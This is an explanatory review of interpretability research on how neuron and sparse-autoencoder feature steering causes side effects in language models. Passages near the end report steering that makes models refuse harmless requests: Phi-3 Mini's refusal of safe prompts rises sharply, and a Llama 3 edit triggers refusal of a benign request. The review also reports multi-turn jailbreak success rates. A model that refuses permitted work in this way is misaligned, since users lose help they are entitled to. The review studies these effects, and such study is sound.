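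However, the scores can fail to screen out units with massive negative activations. The clamping and toxicity studies by Suau and colleagues record each unit's highest value in a text. If a massive activation is positive, the highest value is that near-constant spike, and the unit looks uninformative. But both massive activations in LLaMA2-13B are negative, at about −1,278 and −788, so the highest value comes from another token, where the unit may well vary with the topic. Such a unit could score well for a concept, and clamping it on every token would erase the spike on the first token.

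DSI chooses units by their effect on the output, which in principle gives less protection, because a unit that every task depends on has a large effect on any concept. However, DSI edits only the outputs of attention heads, where Qin and colleagues found no comparable collapse. When they zeroed the 1,000 highest-ranked attention units, perplexity rose from 13.5 to 14.8 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 18.2 to 109 in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. DSI also left the start marker unedited on AxBench. In models whose massive activations occur only on the first token, this keeps an edit from overwriting those activations directly, even if the search selected the wrong coordinate.

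## Neurons that change confidence but not the top prediction, and how later layers compensate

Editing the keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B ruined accuracy while barely changing perplexity. Editing some other neurons usually leaves the most probable token in place but changes its probability. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two such kinds, both in the last layer. Entropy neurons make the whole distribution flatter, and token-frequency neurons shift it towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. An accuracy test can miss the effects of editing either kind. Edits to other units can look harmless because later layers offset them.

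### How entropy neurons flatten the distribution

A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final internal vector and that token's stored vector, and the model turns these logits into probabilities. An entropy neuron has an unusually long output vector whose dot product with every token's stored vector is nearly the same. The neuron therefore adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which barely changes the probabilities. Training penalises large weights, so a vector this long should have shrunk if it had no other effect.

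To find where these vectors point, Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 768 directions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly each one affects the logits. The effect drops almost to zero after about the 755th direction. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the last dozen or so directions.

Their output there still lengthens the vector. Just before computing the logits, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the average coordinate and divides by the standard deviation. If the centred vector has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds 7.5 at a right angle to it, the new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 7.5^2} = 12.5$. After normalisation, the rest of the vector and every logit are therefore 0.8 times their former size.

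Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by setting one neuron at a time to its average activation and measuring the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the edit with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Because this design compares each neuron with itself, it depends less on matching edit sizes than the random controls in the toxicity and language studies did.

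Researchers have also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2's RMSNorm doesn't centre its input as LayerNorm does, but it shrinks the logits in the same way. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a high overlap between the entropy neurons of base models and those of their post-trained versions, so further training seems to leave these neurons in place.

### What accuracy and loss miss

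Suppose the logits for two tokens are 2 and 0, giving probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying both logits by 0.8 changes the probabilities to 0.83 and 0.17. The KL divergence, with the unedited model as $P$, is

$$0.881 \ln\frac{0.881}{0.832} + 0.119 \ln\frac{0.119}{0.168} \approx 0.009 \text{ nats}$$

The top token stays the same, as it would for any positive factor, so a test that checks only whether the most probable token is correct would give the same score. Text generated by always taking the most probable token would not change either. But a program that samples from the probabilities would now pick the second token about 40% more often.

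Loss is more sensitive to this change than accuracy, but it still rises only slightly if the model is well calibrated. If the original probabilities match how often each token comes next, the average loss rises by exactly the KL divergence, from 0.365 to 0.375 nats (2.5%). Entropy, $-\sum_w p(w) \ln p(w)$, which measures how spread out the distribution is, rises from 0.365 to 0.453 nats (24%). Similarly, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%.

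Increases and decreases in loss can also offset each other in the average. Stolfo and colleagues examined neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small by capping its activation at its average. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss from that mistake.

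Neuron 2378 has its largest effect on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues showed GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. The model can copy from the first copy when it reads the second, so it becomes very confident. Capping the neuron at its average activation on the first copy cut the entropy on the second by up to 70%.

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when larger models answer questions about a supplied document. Setting the 30 strongest entropy neurons to their average values consistently lowered the entropy of the answers in three models, while doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. But entropy neurons have much longer output vectors than most neurons, so the random edit was probably smaller even though it covered more neurons.

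A search for neurons that detect a concept could select an entropy neuron by accident. If toxic comments repeat phrases more often than polite ones, a neuron that responds to repetition will score above 0.5 as a toxicity detector, and damping it will make the model more confident on all repetitive text. Any edit that lengthens or shortens the final vector also changes confidence in this way, whichever neurons it targets.

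### Token-frequency neurons

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text. This distribution is unconditional because it ignores the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues computed it for Pythia-410M from the model's training data and found that the less confident the model is, the closer its output is to this distribution.

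Token-frequency neurons change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, $f(w)$. If such a neuron adds $\beta$ times the log-frequency, the new probabilities are

$$p'(w) \propto p(w)\, f(w)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of a token relative to one 10,000 times less common rises by a factor of $10{,}000^{0.05}$, or about 1.6. This shift affects text on every topic. Unlike a uniform scaling of the logits, it can change the top token when two candidates are close.

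In a test like the one for entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average, then restored the part of the logits along the log-frequency direction. For five selected neurons in Pythia-410M, the restoration undid a substantial part of the change in loss.

Neuron 417 in the last layer suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet activating it moves the output closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur. Whether an edit brings the model nearer to ordinary word frequencies therefore depends on the model's existing bias as well as the neuron's output vector.

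### Later layers that make up for an edit

A unit's direct effect is what its output adds to a token's logit if the later layers' outputs don't change. Its total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the unit and lets the later layers respond. The total effect ought to be larger, because ablating the unit should also disrupt later computations that rely on it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers partly compensated for ablating an earlier one, for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer with its output on a different prompt, a method known as resample ablation. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes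 contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the most probable token's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, the method that earlier researchers had suspected of causing later layers to compensate. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which rewards redundancy.

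Steering edits are usually much smaller than a whole layer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of the models. In their illustration, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found this repair for many later heads in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

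Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every logit grows. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

With a logit of 15, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% change in the divisor is enough for the repair in the illustration. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

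This part of the compensation restores the correct token's logit by enlarging all the logits, which makes the distribution sharper, just as switching off an entropy neuron does. It therefore doesn't protect against side effects. A researcher who tracks only the correct token's logit would see a recovery and miss this second change to the distribution.

A few neurons in later feed-forward layers account for much of the remaining compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons differ between prompts, so a few test prompts can't show which parts of the model an edit relies on.

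### Backups or counterweights?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some units oppose a signal all the time, and that their opposition disappears when the signal does. On this account, no part switches on when another fails, though the word "repair" suggests that one does.

They asked four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Rather than delete these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved them along a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $-1$ it has its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

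$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 units. It was negative for 52 of them, the counterweights, and positive for the other 16, which pass the signal on. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that activates only after a failure would have produced a flat line followed by a rise.

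This is good evidence for counterweights in one task, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda do. However, the two studies made different edits, and swapping a neuron's value for one from a similar statement doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector the way removing a head's output does.

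On this scale, zeroing a neuron can do more than remove its signal. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 3 ($\lambda = 0$) removes the information about truth. Setting it to zero ($\lambda = -3$) signals "false" three times as strongly as the false statement would. Setting a neuron to its average activation comes closer to $\lambda = 0$ overall, but can still be far from it on individual statements.

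### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much repair depends on a model's size. They used six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". After zeroing heads that copy the answer from the prompt, they split the result exactly:

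$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $H$ is the fall in the score and $D$ is the direct effect the edit removed. $R$ comes from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppress it less, $B$ is the net response of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

When the edit removed 0.5 logits, the smallest model recovered about 0.55, leaving its score slightly higher than before. The largest recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that the suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has less suppression to reduce.

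Gupta and colleagues tested whether the responding heads limit the damage by holding them at their values from the unedited run. The table gives the results, in logits, for three of the models on 2,000 new prompts.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Fall in score, all heads free to respond | Fall, backup heads held fixed | Fall, backup and suppressing heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
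| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ablating the copying heads changes the score by nearly their full effect when the responding heads are held fixed. Without that control, the copying heads appear useless or slightly harmful. The largest model also has heads that compensate for the ablation, but they prevent a smaller share of the damage.

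These results cover one narrow task and an older family of models, although the trend also appeared in OPT, another older family. They are still a reason not to assume that an edit with few side effects in a small model will have as few in a large one.

### Disturbances that fade, up to a point

Models also tolerate small disturbances that don't remove anything in particular. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last token's vector after the first layer with a blend of the vectors from two prompts, gradually shifting the blend from one to the other. When the prompts were unrelated, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. In untrained models, it changed almost steadily. The jump became sharper with more training and with model size, up to the largest models tested (7 billion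 parameters).

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found related behaviour in Llama 3 and 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they inserted artificial vectors, later layers gradually made the vectors behave more like those from real text. They argue that steering works by pushing a vector from one basin into another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing one token's vector into the basin associated with refusal was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

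If this is right, side effects could stay close to zero over a range of edit strengths and then appear suddenly, so a test at a low strength is weak evidence about side effects at a higher one.

Only the output distribution shows whether the effect of an edit has gone. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked a vector added to the residual stream and found that the change along the vector's own direction decayed over later layers. The edited stream also became more similar in direction to the unedited one. Neither finding shows that the effect disappeared, because later layers may have moved part of the change into other directions, and the angle between two vectors can shrink simply because both have grown.

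The tolerance is slightly weaker in directions that correspond to concepts. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) pushed vectors in an early layer of six models along directions for concepts such as gender or wealth, and along mixtures of two such directions. They measured how far they had to push before a late layer changed markedly, and summarised the results with an exponent $p$, which is 2 if the model's response depends only on the size of the push and not on whether its direction is pure or mixed. The median was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones.

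The difference appeared in every variation tested, but it is small. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them needs a push $\sqrt{2}/2^{1/p}$ times as large as either needs alone, which is about 5% larger at $p = 2.3$.

In an example from Gemma-2-9B, pushes along the gender and wealth directions changed the late layer's activations more than random pushes of the same size. A random control of matched size can therefore understate how much an edit disturbs the model. A better control may be the average difference between activations from unrelated texts, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used as their strictest baseline.

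Edits of equal size in opposite directions can also have different effects. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that ablating a learned feature affects performance much more than doubling it, although both edits change the feature's activation by the same amount. Turning a unit off disrupts the model less than turning it up when the unit is inactive, but not necessarily when it is active.

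### Why was the measured effect small?

A small effect can mean that the unit did little on the test text, that another part of the model compensated, or that the test could not measure the change. The experiments above suggest how to tell these apart.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit did little | Measure its direct effect, then repeat the edit with likely compensating parts held at their unedited values | Both effects are small |
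| Another part took over | The same | The output changes more when those parts can't respond |
| The test could not see the change | Measure KL divergence over the whole vocabulary | The divergence is clearly above zero while accuracy or the chosen logit stays the same |

The direct effect is a poor measure of the influence of units in early layers, which mostly act through later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Holding everything after an early unit fixed would block its normal influence along with any compensation. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by fixing only the heads that had responded most on a separate set of prompts. As a control, they instead fixed heads that had hardly responded.

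If another part of the model compensates for an edit and the full output distribution is unchanged, the edit has no side effect on that text. A researcher would still be wrong to conclude that the edited unit is unimportant, because the edit is harmless only while the other part compensates, and a second edit might disable that part.

A better measure may not be enough to detect a change that a test missed, because the test text must also trigger the change. For example, KL divergence on varied prose could still miss most of what neuron 2378 does in GPT-2, since the neuron's largest measured effect appears when a passage repeats.

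## Steering single learned features in Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 Mini

The edits described so far changed units built into the model, and one clear cause of side effects was that a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. Learned features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a model's activations, are meant to be cleaner units. If each feature represents one concept, strengthening it should change only behaviour related to that concept. In 2024, researchers tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from Anthropic, and Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. In both models, steering a single feature also changed behaviour with no obvious connection to its concept.

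### From neurons to learned features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a tiny language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition may be one reason. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if most features are rare, because few are active at the same time.

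Bricken and colleagues also show that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron to help it predict which of four equally likely tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 = 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two tokens.

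An SAE looks for directions that need not line up with neurons. For an activation vector $x$, it computes the strength of each feature $i$ and then rebuilds the vector from the active ones:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and training adjusts $w_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

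The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, so the trained SAE uses only a few at a time.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest has about 34 million features, although roughly 65% of them never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Fewer than 300 fire on an average token, and together they account for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responds to text that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. Turning this feature up makes the model write about the bridge.

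Clamping feature $i$ to a value $c$ works as it does for a neuron, with the feature's direction in place of the output vector:

$$\Delta x = (c - f_i)\, d_i$$

This holds only if the researcher adds back the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Otherwise, the edit would also remove up to 35% of the variance in Claude's activations at every token, a side effect unrelated to the concept.

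In the SAE for Phi-3 Mini, one feature is only 0.004% of the 24,576 in the dictionary, but editing it generally changes all 3,072 coordinates of the residual stream. Every neuron in the next layer takes those coordinates as input. Making the same change by editing neurons would usually require changing a great many of them.

Superposition also gives a reason to expect side effects from strong steering in particular. Shi and colleagues explain that reading one feature also picks up any active feature whose direction overlaps with it, and that a non-linear readout such as ReLU can suppress this interference as long as it is rare and small. Suppose two features' directions have a cosine of 0.05, and values below 1 have no effect when the model reads the second feature. At a normal peak of 10, the first feature adds 0.5 to the second, which is too little to have an effect. If steering raises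 the first feature to 40, it adds 2, and the model starts to act as if the second concept were present too. With thousands of overlapping directions, strong steering could switch on many small false signals.

SAE features may not be the model's own units. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A feature can have a convincing description and a measurable effect without being something the model uses, so researchers still have to measure the side effects of steering it.

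### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports the first broad test of this kind. The researchers chose 29 features from the 34-million-feature SAE, mostly related to social bias and politics, and added a constant multiple of each feature's direction to the residual stream. They varied this multiple, which they call the steering factor, from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They measured bias with BBQ, which scores nine kinds of social bias in question answering, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

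For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA showed a similar pattern. Surprisingly, the range was the same for features as different as Asian food, hate speech and agreement. The simplest explanation is that the loss of ability depends mainly on steering strength, though the researchers did not test this by steering in random directions.

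Even within the safe range, where steering did little harm to exam scores, it changed more than the chosen concept. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, but it also raised the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, whereas the immigration feature changed that share by only 3.9 points.

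*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt asks the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude offers six completions. Five refer to the nurse as "she" or "her" and one as "he". With the gender feature at 5, it offers one completion, with "she", and adds a few sentences on why people often use that pronoun for nurses. At 12, it ignores the nurse and talks about men in elementary teaching. The answer at 5 is fluent and correct, so an exam would not detect the change, but the model no longer offers varied completions and has started to comment on gender.

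The best result came from turning up either of two features, "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance", which tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy on BBQ, and a model can look less biased because it has become worse at answering. The multiple-perspectives feature did not reduce accuracy, so its result is more convincing.

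A third feature, for political neutrality, raises a similar worry. Steering with it raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutral. But if each question has two options, a model that picked at random would also give the anti-abortion answer 50% of the time. The steady MMLU scores are evidence against random picking, but they don't rule it out for questions of opinion.

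The measurements are also noisy. The researchers drew ten samples per question, so the estimate for a question that the model answers either way with equal probability has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Averaging over many questions reduces this error, but the curves still fluctuate near a steering factor of zero. Reading the probabilities of the options directly would have removed the sampling noise but required more engineering. The edit also applied to the whole prompt, so it changed how the model processed each question as well as how it answered.

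### Would a prompt have spilled over as much?

For comparison with the anti-abortion feature, Durmus gives results for prompts that told the unedited model which views to hold. Five prompts were on abortion and five on immigration, and each set ranged from strongly in favour to strongly against. The table shows the difference between opposite prompts, in percentage points. The intended change is the change on the topic of the feature or prompt.

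| What changed | Intended change | Change on the other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, from −5 to 5 | +50 | +21.6 |
| Abortion prompt, "generally" for to "generally" against | +70.2 | +35.2 |
| Abortion prompt, "strongly" for to "strongly" against | +55.0 | +7.6 |
| Immigration prompt, "generally" for to "cautious" | +47.6 | +22.3 |
| Immigration prompt, "strongly" for to "strongly" against | +48.8 | +12.3 |

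The spillover is 43% of the intended change for the feature and 14% to 50% for the prompts, depending on which pair one compares. The strong prompts gave odd results. Telling the model to support unrestricted abortion rights produced 41% anti-immigration answers, compared with 16% for the milder version. Because the figures are so erratic, one can conclude only that the feature was not clearly worse than a prompt.

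Some of this spillover may not be a side effect, because even an ideal edit, which only filters the model's own texts for the concept, could produce it. If people who write against abortion are also more likely to write against immigration, and the model has learned this, texts filtered for opposition to abortion will lean against immigration too. A fair test would compare the 21.6 points with this correlation in the unedited model's texts, which nobody measured. The correlation can't explain the whole result, though, because filtering for anti-immigration texts should move immigration answers more than filtering for anti-abortion texts does.

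The weak immigration feature has a simpler explanation. The appendix describes it as the concept of immigrants taking jobs from native workers. People mention that idea to argue for it, to refute it or to report that others believe it, and there is no reason to expect a feature that responds to all three to push the model towards agreement.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests more often without retraining it. Their sparse autoencoder reads the residual stream after the sixth layer. They asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped candidate features to an activation of 12 and counted refusals on 250 test prompts. Feature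 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts most consistently.

For the main tests, they clamped this feature to 10 or 12 and added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so the edit shifted the model's activations along only one direction. Wild Guard and XSTest both contain safe and unsafe prompts. The safe prompts in XSTest sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In the multi-turn attacks, another model leads Phi-3 Mini towards a harmful answer over up to ten turns. The benchmarks for general ability include TruthfulQA, which the toxicity study also used, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

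| Measure (%) | No edit | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

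Clamping the feature improves safety, even against attacks unlike the prompt that O'Brien and colleagues used to find it, but it also makes the model refuse more safe prompts. Clamping to 10 multiplied the odds of refusing an unsafe Wild Guard prompt by about 7 and the odds of refusing a safe one by about 11. Comparing odds accounts for the model already refusing most unsafe prompts, which left less room for improvement. The clamp seems to push the model towards refusing any request, as one would expect from an edit that is always on.

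The exam results are harder to explain. With the clamp at 12, the model got barely half as many MMLU questions right as before, where random guessing would score 25%. Refusals don't account for the drop, because O'Brien and colleagues found none in any of the benchmarks. Accuracy fell in every subject area, including mathematics. The steered model also chose option C far more often than any other letter, which is a clear side effect because it has nothing to do with refusal.

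O'Brien and colleagues ran a control that counts against the idea that strengthening refusal necessarily damages general ability. They amplified feature 216, which they picked from the same Molotov refusal and which makes the model discuss Western philosophy whatever the question. This also reduced benchmark scores, in some cases by more than the refusal feature did. In one answer, the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. O'Brien and colleagues therefore attribute the lower scores to their method of steering in general, not to a trade-off between safety and ability.

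This is the most informative experiment in the study, because without it the losses would look like a result of making the model safer. However, it tests only one unrelated feature, and the model may lose marks on maths problems because the edit makes it bring in philosophy, as intended. The study also did not compare the edit with an equally large change in a random direction.

A developer can avoid some of the side effects by steering only when it is needed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest running a classifier on each prompt and clamping the feature only if the classifier flags the prompt as suspicious. The model would be unedited on all other prompts, so its output distribution there would not change. The side effects would be the same as before on flagged prompts, including safe ones flagged by mistake.

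### When a feature fires and what it does

Both groups encountered a mismatch between a feature's name and its steering effects. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, but steering depends on what the later layers do when it is active. SAE training doesn't connect the two, because the SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, without using the model's output. Anthropic concludes that one can't reliably predict a feature's effects from the contexts in which it fires. Partly for this reason, O'Brien and colleagues chose their feature by clamping candidates and counting refusals.

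Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether a feature has a consistent effect at all. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and records the change in the logits of all tokens each time. It scales each change to length 1, giving vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and averages the cosine between every pair:

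$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If removing the feature always shifts the output in the same direction, $C$ is 1. If removing it shifts the output one way in two contexts and the opposite way in a third, the three pairs have cosines of 1, −1 and −1, so their mean is $C = -\tfrac13$. When the effects don't share a direction, further tests check whether they point in opposite directions along one line, form a few clusters, or stay within a small number of dimensions.

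Hoang and colleagues applied this to three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the middle of Gemma-2-2B. One group of features helps the model recall which country a city is in. The table covers those that were active in at least eight contexts.

| Type of SAE | Features tested | One consistent direction | Some low-dimensional structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
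| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Only 25 of the 10,632 features for stable facts, or about 0.2%, always shift the output in the same direction, even though stable facts are where one would most expect consistency. Another 239 features were active across tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule, and only three of them had a consistent direction. That makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to make different tokens more likely each time.

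A feature's effect can be strong even if it is inconsistent. Hoang and colleagues removed nine of the features that one type of SAE uses in a labelling task, and the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. As a control, they removed 20 other sets of nine features that fire about as often and as strongly, and accuracy stayed at 93.6% on average. The nine features clearly matter for the task, but editing any of them has no single predictable effect on the output.

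The pushed direction in the residual stream is always the same, so the variation must come from later layers. A test for side effects on one kind of prompt is therefore poor evidence about another kind. The study is limited to one small model, and more than half of the country features fit none of the patterns. It also removes features that are already active, whereas a strong clamp might override the context and have a more uniform effect, though not necessarily the intended one. Since so few features are consistent, researchers have started looking for ways to identify in advance the ones that steer cleanly.

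Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that the effect can also change with the strength of the push. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires when the model says it has no thoughts or feelings of its own. If the label described what the feature does, a positive push should produce more disclaimers. They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and pushed along the feature's direction by different amounts. In the layer where they did this, the residual stream vectors for prompt tokens have an average length of about 1,577.

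| Push | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was steered up or down. At +500, the model wrote like a mystic, telling the user it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these answers soon became repetitive, so the example partly shows the model breaking down. Steering a similarly labeled feature in Gemma-2-2B-it at −200 gave a clearer result, because the text stayed as varied as normal. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, while the share written as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. A researcher who counted only disclaimers would have reported that the edit worked and missed the switch to "we".

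It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 Qwen features most closely tied to this kind of answer and found no other clean case, because the model's text usually degraded before the steering was strong enough to change its voice.

### Activations pushed out of range

Anthropic suggests that adding a large constant may put the model into "ungrammatical" internal states, meaning combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. Such states did not occur in training, so there is no reason to expect the layers after the edit to produce sensible output from them.

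The lengths in the Qwen experiments show how far the edits move the residual stream. On tokens that the model writes itself, the vector has an average length of about 840. Adding a push of 1,000 at a right angle gives

$$\sqrt{840^2 + 1000^2} \approx 1306$$

which is 1.55 times the original length. The new vector has a cosine of 0.64 with the old one, so it has turned by 50 degrees. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured almost exactly this, a ratio of 1.57 and a cosine of 0.64. The length alone is not unusual, since prompt tokens have longer vectors than that. What is unusual is that one feature's direction now makes up more than half of the squared length, when normally many features share it.

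When the next layer normalises the vector, everything else in it, including the grammar and the subject of the question, shrinks to about two thirds of its former size, regardless of the push's direction. This could explain why all 29 Claude features had the same safe range and why steering a philosophy feature damaged Phi-3 Mini as much as steering a refusal feature. Neither study reported how far its edits moved the activations, so this is only a plausible explanation.

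Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed Qwen by the same amount along 50 random directions and had it answer six prompts, including requests for a tomato soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre. The variety of words in its answers fell to 0.65 of the normal level. Pushing it equally far along a feature for philosophy of mind also gave 0.65. By this measure, steering along this learned feature did no more damage than steering at random, and the size of the push accounts for the whole loss.

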